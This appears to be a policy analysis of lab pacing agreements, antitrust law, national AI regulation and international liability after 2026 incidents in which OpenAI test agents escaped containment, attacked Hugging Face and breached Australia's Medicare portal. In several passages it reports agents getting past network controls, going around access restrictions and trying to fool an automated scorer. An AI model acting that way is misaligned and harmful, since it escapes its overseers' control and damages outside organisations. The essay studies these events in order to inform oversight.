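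The likely reason is that continuing had become dangerous for the labs themselves. Another breach could have brought lawsuits, new restrictions and the loss of customers. Suppose continuing reduces a lab's payoff by *c*, the expected harm to itself. If its rival holds back, the lab gets 4 − *c* by continuing and 3 by holding back. If its rival continues, the lab gets 2 − *c* by continuing and 1 by holding back. Once *c* is greater than 1, holding back is better in both cases, so the lab pauses without any promise from its rival.

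This explanation comes after the fact, but it implies something testable, that a lab should resume when it thinks it has reduced the danger to itself, even if the danger to others remains. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. It paused again in September, after an agent got past network controls during training. This pattern fits a company managing its own risk, and it gives little reason to expect a long pause for the sake of outsiders.

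Astral Codex Ten argues more strongly against stopping alone. Its author estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and thinks progress could even speed up if the company's staff and computing power moved to the leading lab. He would rather have a safety-minded company stay in the race and push for a joint slowdown. The 10% figure is a guess about the overall pace of AI and doesn't cover accidents in a lab's own tests.

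### Competition law

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs say the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when the heads of the other three companies publicly backed Amodei's essay. They also cite the July letter as an earlier sign of coordination.

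The plaintiffs' complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking the government for regulation. They still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of one, especially since the firmest promise that followed was OpenAI's offer to admit evaluators.

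A real agreement to slow down would be harder to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, could apply to it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, because it exists mainly to help companies do research together, and an agreement to slow down would have them do less research.

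For a safety agreement to work, labs would need to promise one another restraint, watch for cheating and punish it. Companies that fix prices do the same, so the agreement would look like a cartel. A vague expression of support is legally safer than a detailed agreement with monitoring and fines, but much less likely to change what labs do.

The threat of lawsuits makes an agreement harder to sustain. If joint restraint exposes each lab to an expected legal cost *L*, the agreement is stable only when the expected fine, *pF*, exceeds 1 + *L*. With a fine of 2 and a legal cost of 0.5, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 75%. If the legal cost exceeds 1, both labs are better off continuing than keeping the agreement.

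Amodei anticipated the problem and, CBS News reports, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The White House accord instead has its signatories meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warned in October that even this might raise competition concerns. The government's position is awkward because Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the White House task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. According to Baker Botts, he is investigating several labs and has warned that companies may use safety rules as an anti-competitive "moat".

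Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to an agreement about the pace of development. It is a weaker excuse for failing to admit evaluators, isolate tests or warn a victim, because a lab can do these things without its rivals' consent.

### Secrecy and dependent evaluators

Even with a legal waiver, labs would struggle to check on one another. A lab's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and anyone looking for a hidden training run would have to see many of them. Outsiders also don't know what to look for. For example, the public learned of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only because of the attack.

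Even OpenAI overlooked a running version when it tried to shut down that family of models in July. If a lab can be wrong about what its own computers are doing, a rival has little chance of knowing. A third party with inside access could see more and report whether a lab was keeping its promises without revealing the lab's methods.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best available example of what such access allows. Singh reports that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let the investigators reconstruct how the agents had worked together. But their access depended on OpenAI's invitation, and METR's concern about being invited again influenced some of its choices as it wrote its report.

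This kind of dependence can undermine an agreement that seems well monitored, because an evaluator must both notice a violation and report it. Suppose an evaluator would notice 80% of violations but report only 60% of those it noticed. The chance that a violation is reported would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is just below what the agreement needs with a fine of 2. Evaluators who withhold findings for fear of losing access could be less useful to an agreement than ones who see less but can speak freely.

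Payment can make evaluators dependent too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to the pacing plan, says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The article also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

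The family connection is weak evidence of bias in an investigation of OpenAI, though it would matter more if METR were judging Anthropic. The reported fee is a more direct concern, because a firm that could earn $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the labs they assess, and a system would rate and assign them so that companies could not choose a lenient one. Labs could pay into a common fund for evaluations now, but as long as each lab chooses and pays its own evaluator, outsiders have good reason to doubt a favourable report.

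### The dispute over open-weight models

Labs also disagree about what an agreement should restrain. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies behind July's open letter defending open-weight models, Perrigo reports. Anthropic did not join them and issued its own statement, in which Amodei said testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous. Anthropic also used the statement to call for action against industrial-scale distillation, Willison notes. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Stopping it would protect Anthropic's business and slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

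Supporters of open models point to Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after the attack. Nvidia said the incident showed that defenders are at a disadvantage when they can't run advanced AI on their own machines. Public Citizen concludes from the same events that regulators should be able to remove dangerous systems, but that power would be of little use against a model anyone can download.

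The two sides even disagree about what GLM-5.2 did. Perrigo reports Hugging Face's claim that the company could detect the intrusion only by using the model. Astral Codex Ten replies that the model only analysed the records afterwards and failed to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Astral Codex Ten on detection, because the company's monitoring system had already flagged the attack. But Astral Codex Ten goes too far in saying that the agents got everything they wanted and then left, since Hugging Face locked out those that remained. The open model helped the company understand the attack rather than stop it.

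This disagreement makes a common rule difficult to write. Amodei considers it reckless to publish a highly capable model without testing it first, while Nvidia believes a ban on publishing would weaken defenders. In the terms of the model, the labs do not agree on which actions count as holding back.

Publication also weakens any penalty. A lab caught secretly continuing a training run can stop, but it cannot take back a model it has published, however large the fine. Checks would have to come before release and cover developers outside the agreement, whose models trail the best closed ones by only months. The White House accord does not solve this problem even among its members. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models, have now promised to monitor their models during deployment, but they cannot monitor copies that other people run.

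## What national governments can oversee

Governments can impose a legal duty to answer questions and a penalty for refusing, both of which agreements among labs lack. How much a national body can oversee depends on what it may see, what it may order, whom it may punish and when those powers begin. Most AI laws apply once a company releases a model, but the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were still in training or testing. Any regulator would therefore find it hard to oversee the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which was never released.

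### The European Union

The EU has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and agents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

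The Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut its products off from the EU market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The article adds that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it.

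The European Commission needs its new powers over AI companies. By May, before those powers began, it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, which Britain's AISI had already tested. OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber model, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes regulators who depended on companies volunteering. The Commission can now demand access it previously had to request, but it still has to learn how to test such models well.

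Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, some of them about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that labs sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She described the requests as a first step, after which the Commission could open an investigation, though some news reports already call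 them one.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. One of its recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts a company's own model if it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the Commission's guidelines, which the law firm Freshfields summarises, treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. A model that a lab relies on to run a service it sells might count, even if no customer can access it, but a research model taking a hacking test probably wouldn't.

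A Commission official says the Commission will not apply the EU's AI rules during testing, but will apply them if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest this reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the rules.

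The lawyers seem to have the stronger case on the text. The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody made the research model available. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose, a description that does not fit an escape well. The Commission's reading is also weak in practice, because a duty that begins when an agent escapes comes too late to require a better sandbox.

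### Britain and the American federal government

Britain has the technical skill that the Commission is trying to build, but AISI has no statutory powers. It could test GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could not have delayed the model's release because of the results or fined OpenAI. It sees unreleased models only if labs offer access. AISI does publish many of its findings, so if a lab ignores those, it does so publicly.

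CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also depends on cooperation from the labs. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second voluntary channel. A lab can submit a model for a classified test of its cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using any of its provisions to justify mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

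This channel could in principle reach a research model. Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the framework invites labs to discuss models still under development. But labs can decline, and the 30 days are counted back from a release that may never happen. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Its listed tasks do not include collecting reports of agents that leave their test environments.

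Secrecy limits what the public can learn from this oversight. A classified benchmark makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting the results of high-stakes AI on "institutional faith". Companies that run hospitals or power grids would have no way to know how dangerous the NSA thought a new model was.

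Older laws may let the government see more of what happens inside a lab. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from the labs it is investigating, and the ban on unfair business practices applies whether or not a company has released the model. But the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers, which may be difficult when the main victim is another company. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, only for breaking a later order. Several American states are also investigating, according to Virkkunen.

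### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most capable models. California's, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering work inside a lab. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

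The Hugging Face attack may still have fallen outside the reporting duty. Most of the incidents on California's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The exception covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but METR and Redwood Research found that they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. A lab's lawyers could argue either way, which is a problem because the rule has to be applied within days.

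New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Neither law lets the state order a lab to stop a test, and $1 million is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

### China's rules

China tightly controls AI services offered to the public but controls laboratory work much less. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before some services launch, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A research model that is never released would be exempt, as it probably would be in the EU.

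General cybersecurity law fills part of the gap. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report major security incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. Victims of an agent would therefore report early, but a lab that had not yet noticed its agents were missing might not. Chinese regulators also cannot suspend an open-weight model once people abroad have downloaded it.

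### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia's experience shows how little the victim of a breach may be told. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed disclosing the breach of the Medicare portal because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, so at least part of the twelve-week delay was a choice. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia, which runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI's agents had accessed at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits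 Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

Existing criminal law has led to no action so far. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. One recommendation, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company meant to break into a computer.

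Other recommendations concern reporting. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists fixed deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, along with protections for companies that report near misses. On the same day the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
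- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not said how large the penalties would be, which companies would qualify or what it means by "rapidly". Parliament will not receive the legislation until 2027.

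The plan would still cover a never-released model more clearly than the EU's Act does, because the duties would fall on any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. If OpenAI sells one model there, it would have to apply security controls to the others it is developing. Inspecting those models is harder because the companies train them abroad. A parliamentary committee's final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" and suggests that labs training offshore could meet this requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes. It also proposes that regulators not base penalties on compulsory incident reports, though they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A similar arrangement made pilots willing to report their mistakes.

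### How the powers compare

The table sets these regimes against the seven functions of oversight. The column for Australia describes plans, not law.

| Function | EU | UK (AISI) | US federal government | California | China | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can evaluate models itself | By invitation | Voluntary, partly classified | Labs assess their own models | Assessment before some public launches | Independent evaluation |
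| Containment | Duty to reduce risks, once the Act applies | Advice only | No general rule | Labs follow their own published plans | General network security duties | Security controls during development |
| Reporting | Serious incidents | Voluntary | No general duty on labs | Within 15 days | Major incidents within hours | "Rapidly" |
| Tracing | No special power | None | Criminal investigators | None | Identity checks on some users | Not specified |
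| Access limits | Can restrict a model in the EU | None | Export controls | None | Can restrict public services | Not specified |
| Investigation | Documents and staff interviews | Only with consent | FTC and criminal investigators | Attorney general | Regulators can inspect services | New regulator |
| Stopping | Can withdraw or recall a model | None | Export controls on access | None | Can suspend a service | Not specified |
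| Applies to a never-released model? | Disputed | Only if the lab agrees | Through older laws | Partly | Mostly exempt | Yes |

These regimes are weakest at tracing. None has a rule designed to make every lab search its records when an unknown agent attacks someone. A government that finds an intruder in its systems must either start a criminal investigation or wait for an email, as Australia did.

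### Why the law stops at the laboratory door

Rules that begin at release make sense for most products. A car that fails its crash test hurts nobody outside the test track, and legislators want companies to find defects early without paperwork for every experiment. An agent with internet access is different because testing it can harm outsiders.

Blaine Dillingham of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made this argument days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. In *Control Failure*, he points out that the most capable and least restricted models exist inside labs before they become products, so a single review before release, like the approval of a new drug, would miss them. He wants independent experts to monitor the labs continuously.

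His objection to the alternative can be checked against the dates. A draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI license private auditors to examine labs twice a year. If an auditor visited for one day every six months, the chance of a visit during the 69 days between the agents' first message on 12 May and OpenAI's discovery of its role on 20 July would be 69/182, or 38%. The chance of a visit in the two weeks between the alarm of 27 June and the breach would be about 8%. An auditor who came later could only use the records to explain what had already happened.

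Continuous monitoring costs more and exposes more of a lab's secrets. A cheaper rule would start regulation when a model first uses tools and require continuous monitoring only for tests with the safeguards off. This would exempt most research from continuous monitoring but still cover the tests that led to the 2026 attack.

### Two bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*,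 2026).

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A system must also have cost over $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a newly released model could be exempt for its first year, when least is known about it.

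The penalties may also be too small. A company would pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If most of that came from the system in question, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would regulate more of what happens inside AI labs. It would require audits of developers according to their revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development, not just the sale of a model, in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). That power could have covered OpenAI's tests, but officials might not have used it in July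 because none of them knew that the tests had gone wrong.

The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but she had not produced bill text by late November. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu also opposes a federal ceiling on what states can require. Trahan's version seems wiser while federal rules are untested, because California already has a reporting duty and a federal replacement might take years.

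Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although Lieu wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January. Other members of Congress have proposed narrower measures, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should find and monitor agents. These guidelines might help with tracing but would not require labs to report anything.

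### Prospects after the elections

Lieu will have more influence in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democrats' caucus. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all vote for an AI bill, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

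Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI policy, thinks 60 votes in the Senate are probably achievable but expects that overriding a presidential veto would be hard without weakening the rules. He suggests adding modest measures to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as money for CAISI in the annual defence bill. He also thinks both parties might support whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. Congressional committees can question company staff under oath without the president's consent. Hearings can't stop a test, but they could reveal what the METR and Redwood investigators had no permission to examine, such as who decided to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July.

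A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen. States may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues report that many candidates promised to address issues such as data centres and digital surveillance.

### The case against new rules

The Trump administration opposes most of this. Trump asked in September when any industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress can't rush AI legislation. Executive Order 14409 credits America's lead in AI to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". When the president announced the White House accord, the vice president praised working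 with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

These remarks rest on a serious argument that China will not pause while American labs wait for permits, and that a law that fits today's models may be useless in a year. Voluntary arrangements can also start sooner. The June order set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, whereas the EU began enforcing its AI Act against general-purpose models two years after the Act entered into force. Yet even a voluntary order met opposition. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft after reported pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said then that he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

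The administration's argument is strongest against licensing every model before release, which could delay useful products for months, but it is weak against a duty to warn victims. An email to Services Australia in June would not have slowed OpenAI's research, and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting. The administration's case also leaves out a drawback of waiting, since Australia received no warning for twelve weeks under voluntary arrangements.

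### The June directive and countries that depend on foreign models

The administration has been willing to use its own powers abruptly. Later in June, weeks after the order that ruled out mandatory licensing, it issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The directive was an export-control measure restricting access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, so unlike most AI laws, it applied inside the lab. The shutdown also cut off Americans.

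Raluca Csernatoni and Patryk Pawlak of Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels, wrote *When AI Agents Attack* (2026) while the directive was still in force. They see the directive as proof that one government can suddenly change who may use the most capable models. Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries that same month, so foreign defenders were becoming more dependent on its models just as this risk became clear.

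Suppose a French hospital uses a model from Anthropic, an American company, to find security flaws in its network. The EU can regulate how the hospital uses the model and can remove the model from the market, but it cannot order Anthropic to keep the model running if the US government orders the company to stop. Removing the model from the market is the EU's strongest sanction, but it would harm the hospital as much as the US order would, so it is a poor threat when defenders need the model.

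The directive could also interfere with oversight, because its ban on access by foreign nationals, read literally, covers government testers in London or Brussels. Any country that relies on testing American models would need an exemption for its testers before the next order.

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. Building a European rival to Mythos to reduce that dependence would take years and a great deal of money. A cheaper precaution is to keep a good open-weight model on European machines. It would be some months behind the best closed models, but no foreign government could switch it off. Governments could also ask the United States for advance notice and for exemptions covering hospitals and utilities, though they have little power to make it agree.

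Australia is trying another approach, hoping that its authorities will gain more "access and influence" if companies train their models there. This could make it easier to inspect a lab's machines and enforce testing rules. But it would not protect Australian users from a directive like the one in June, because an American company that trains a model in Sydney still has to obey orders from the US government.

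## Who answers when an agent causes harm across a border

Australia's planned regulator will not exist before 2027, so anyone trying to hold somebody responsible for the Medicare breach has to use older law. Criminal law lets a court punish a person or company, but usually only if they meant to do wrong or knew they were doing it. Civil law makes whoever caused a loss pay for it, typically when they were careless or sold a defective product. The law of state responsibility covers what one government owes another.

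An AI agent can't itself be held legally responsible for harm. In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that software cannot pay damages or appear in court. Courts will therefore look for the person, company or state behind the agent.

### Why hacking offences fit badly

Hacking laws are generally written for hackers who know what they are doing. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe cybercrime treaty that Australia and the United States have joined, requires members to make unauthorised access to computers a crime, but only "when committed intentionally".

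Australian law follows the same pattern. The Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* summarises section 478.1 of the Criminal Code as applying to someone who "knowingly and intentionally" causes unauthorised access to restricted data. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

Prosecutors could prove part of this offence in the Medicare case. The agent got past restrictions to reach files that were not public. Displaying data is enough to count as access under Parliament's 2001 computer offences (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001). The Code also treats a person as causing access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and launching the agent arguably did.

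It is difficult to show that a person had intent or knowledge. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public medicine spending for an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Nothing published suggests that an employee chose the portal or knew about the intrusion at the time. The agent may have recognised the restriction and gone around it, but its reasoning is not any person's knowledge.

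The Code offers one way around this by letting a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. Prosecutors could point to the OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May and didn't shut the agents down. But that evidence concerns other agents in another environment, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins at government websites.

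An offence based on recklessness would fit better, and Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that some criminal statutes already allow one. Under the Australian Code, a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. Any lab that runs a badly contained agent now knows of the risk, but it would be harder to prove what OpenAI knew on 18 June, three weeks before its agents began the Hugging Face attack. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would remove the need to prove this. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, says nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know of the danger.

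Information Age reports that several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but the federal police saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". This leaves a gap in the law. It also means that, without a criminal investigation, the claim that nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach before August rests mainly on the company's own account.

### Negligence and product liability

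Civil law does not usually require intent. To prove negligence, according to Keith, a claimant must show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. OpenAI's admission would help prove causation in the Medicare case. Carelessness is also plausible, since the company could have limited the agent to public pages or monitored it more closely.

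The injury is harder to establish. Australian and American courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss than for injury to people or damage to property. ITPro reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications "minor". Services Australia, which runs the portal, could claim the cost of investigating and repairing it. OpenAI could reply that the agency's security was poor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is already examining why its systems missed the breach.

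Product liability fits this case even less well, because OpenAI was running an internal test and had not sold the agent to anyone. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes a "liability wall" around software in general. American courts mostly compensate for harm in the physical world, nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in writing software, and customers sign contracts in which developers disclaim responsibility. Such disclaimers offer weaker protection in the Medicare case, because Services Australia had not agreed to any contract for the test.

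Even partial liability could make labs more careful. In the earlier example, a lab can spend $2 million isolating a test and avoid expected losses of $1 million to itself and $10 million to others. If courts make the lab pay a share *r* of the losses to others, the precaution saves it 1 + 10*r* million dollars, which exceeds the $2 million cost once *r* is above 10%.

But victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. If the lab tells half of them, those who know must recover over 20% of their losses on average for the precaution to be worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

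Australia could also sue in California, where OpenAI is based. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes AB 316, a Californian law that has applied since January. The law stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove negligence.

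### When a company's conduct becomes a state's

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under the Articles, the acts of ministries, armies and other state organs count as acts of the state, but a private company's acts do so only in special circumstances.

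Article 8 covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The US had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for all their abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the US had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

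Article 11 covers a state that "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The court held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Approval without such a decision is generally not enough.

Neither article makes the United States responsible for the Medicare breach. There is no sign that the American government ordered or controlled OpenAI's test, and it has not adopted the result. The government regulates OpenAI and signed the White House accord with the company, but neither the regulation nor the accord gives it effective control over a particular test. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* reaches a similar conclusion about agents in general, saying their actions are "not directly attributable to a state".

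### What due diligence requires

A state can also be responsible for failing to deal with harm that comes from its territory. The leading case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

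The court said that a state may not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Control of territory does not prove knowledge, but the court accepted circumstantial evidence of it, including Albania's close watch on the channel.

This reasoning suits AI agents in some ways, because the victim does not have to identify the culprit and a failure to warn can itself be the breach. In the Medicare case, however, nothing suggests that the American government knew of the intrusion at the time. Australia could argue that it should have known, and that argument would be stronger for an intrusion today, since the Hugging Face attack has made the danger public. But Albania had a duty to warn of a particular minefield, and knowing that labs sometimes lose track of agents is much less specific.

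States also disagree about whether this duty, known as due diligence, is binding in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that it is. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet satisfied that a specific rule for cyberspace existed, and Britain said in 2021 that there was too little state practice to establish one. The United States has not accepted a binding rule. Australia has said only that a state that knows of such activity and can stop it "should" take reasonable steps. Just Security is right to say only that international law "arguably" imposes the duty.

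### UN norms and cybercrime treaties

In 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to follow 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. One norm restates the Corfu principle, that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". Others encourage states to share information, report software flaws responsibly and help when an attack from their territory threatens another country's critical infrastructure. In 2021 a UN expert group explained that a state should take reasonable steps to end harmful activity it learns of on its territory, but does not have to monitor everything there.

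Australia can cite these agreed norms when it asks the United States for help. The norms are addressed to states, so they do not oblige OpenAI to warn anyone. The norm on helping another state respond to an attack may not apply, since it covers critical infrastructure and a portal for medical statistics probably does not qualify.

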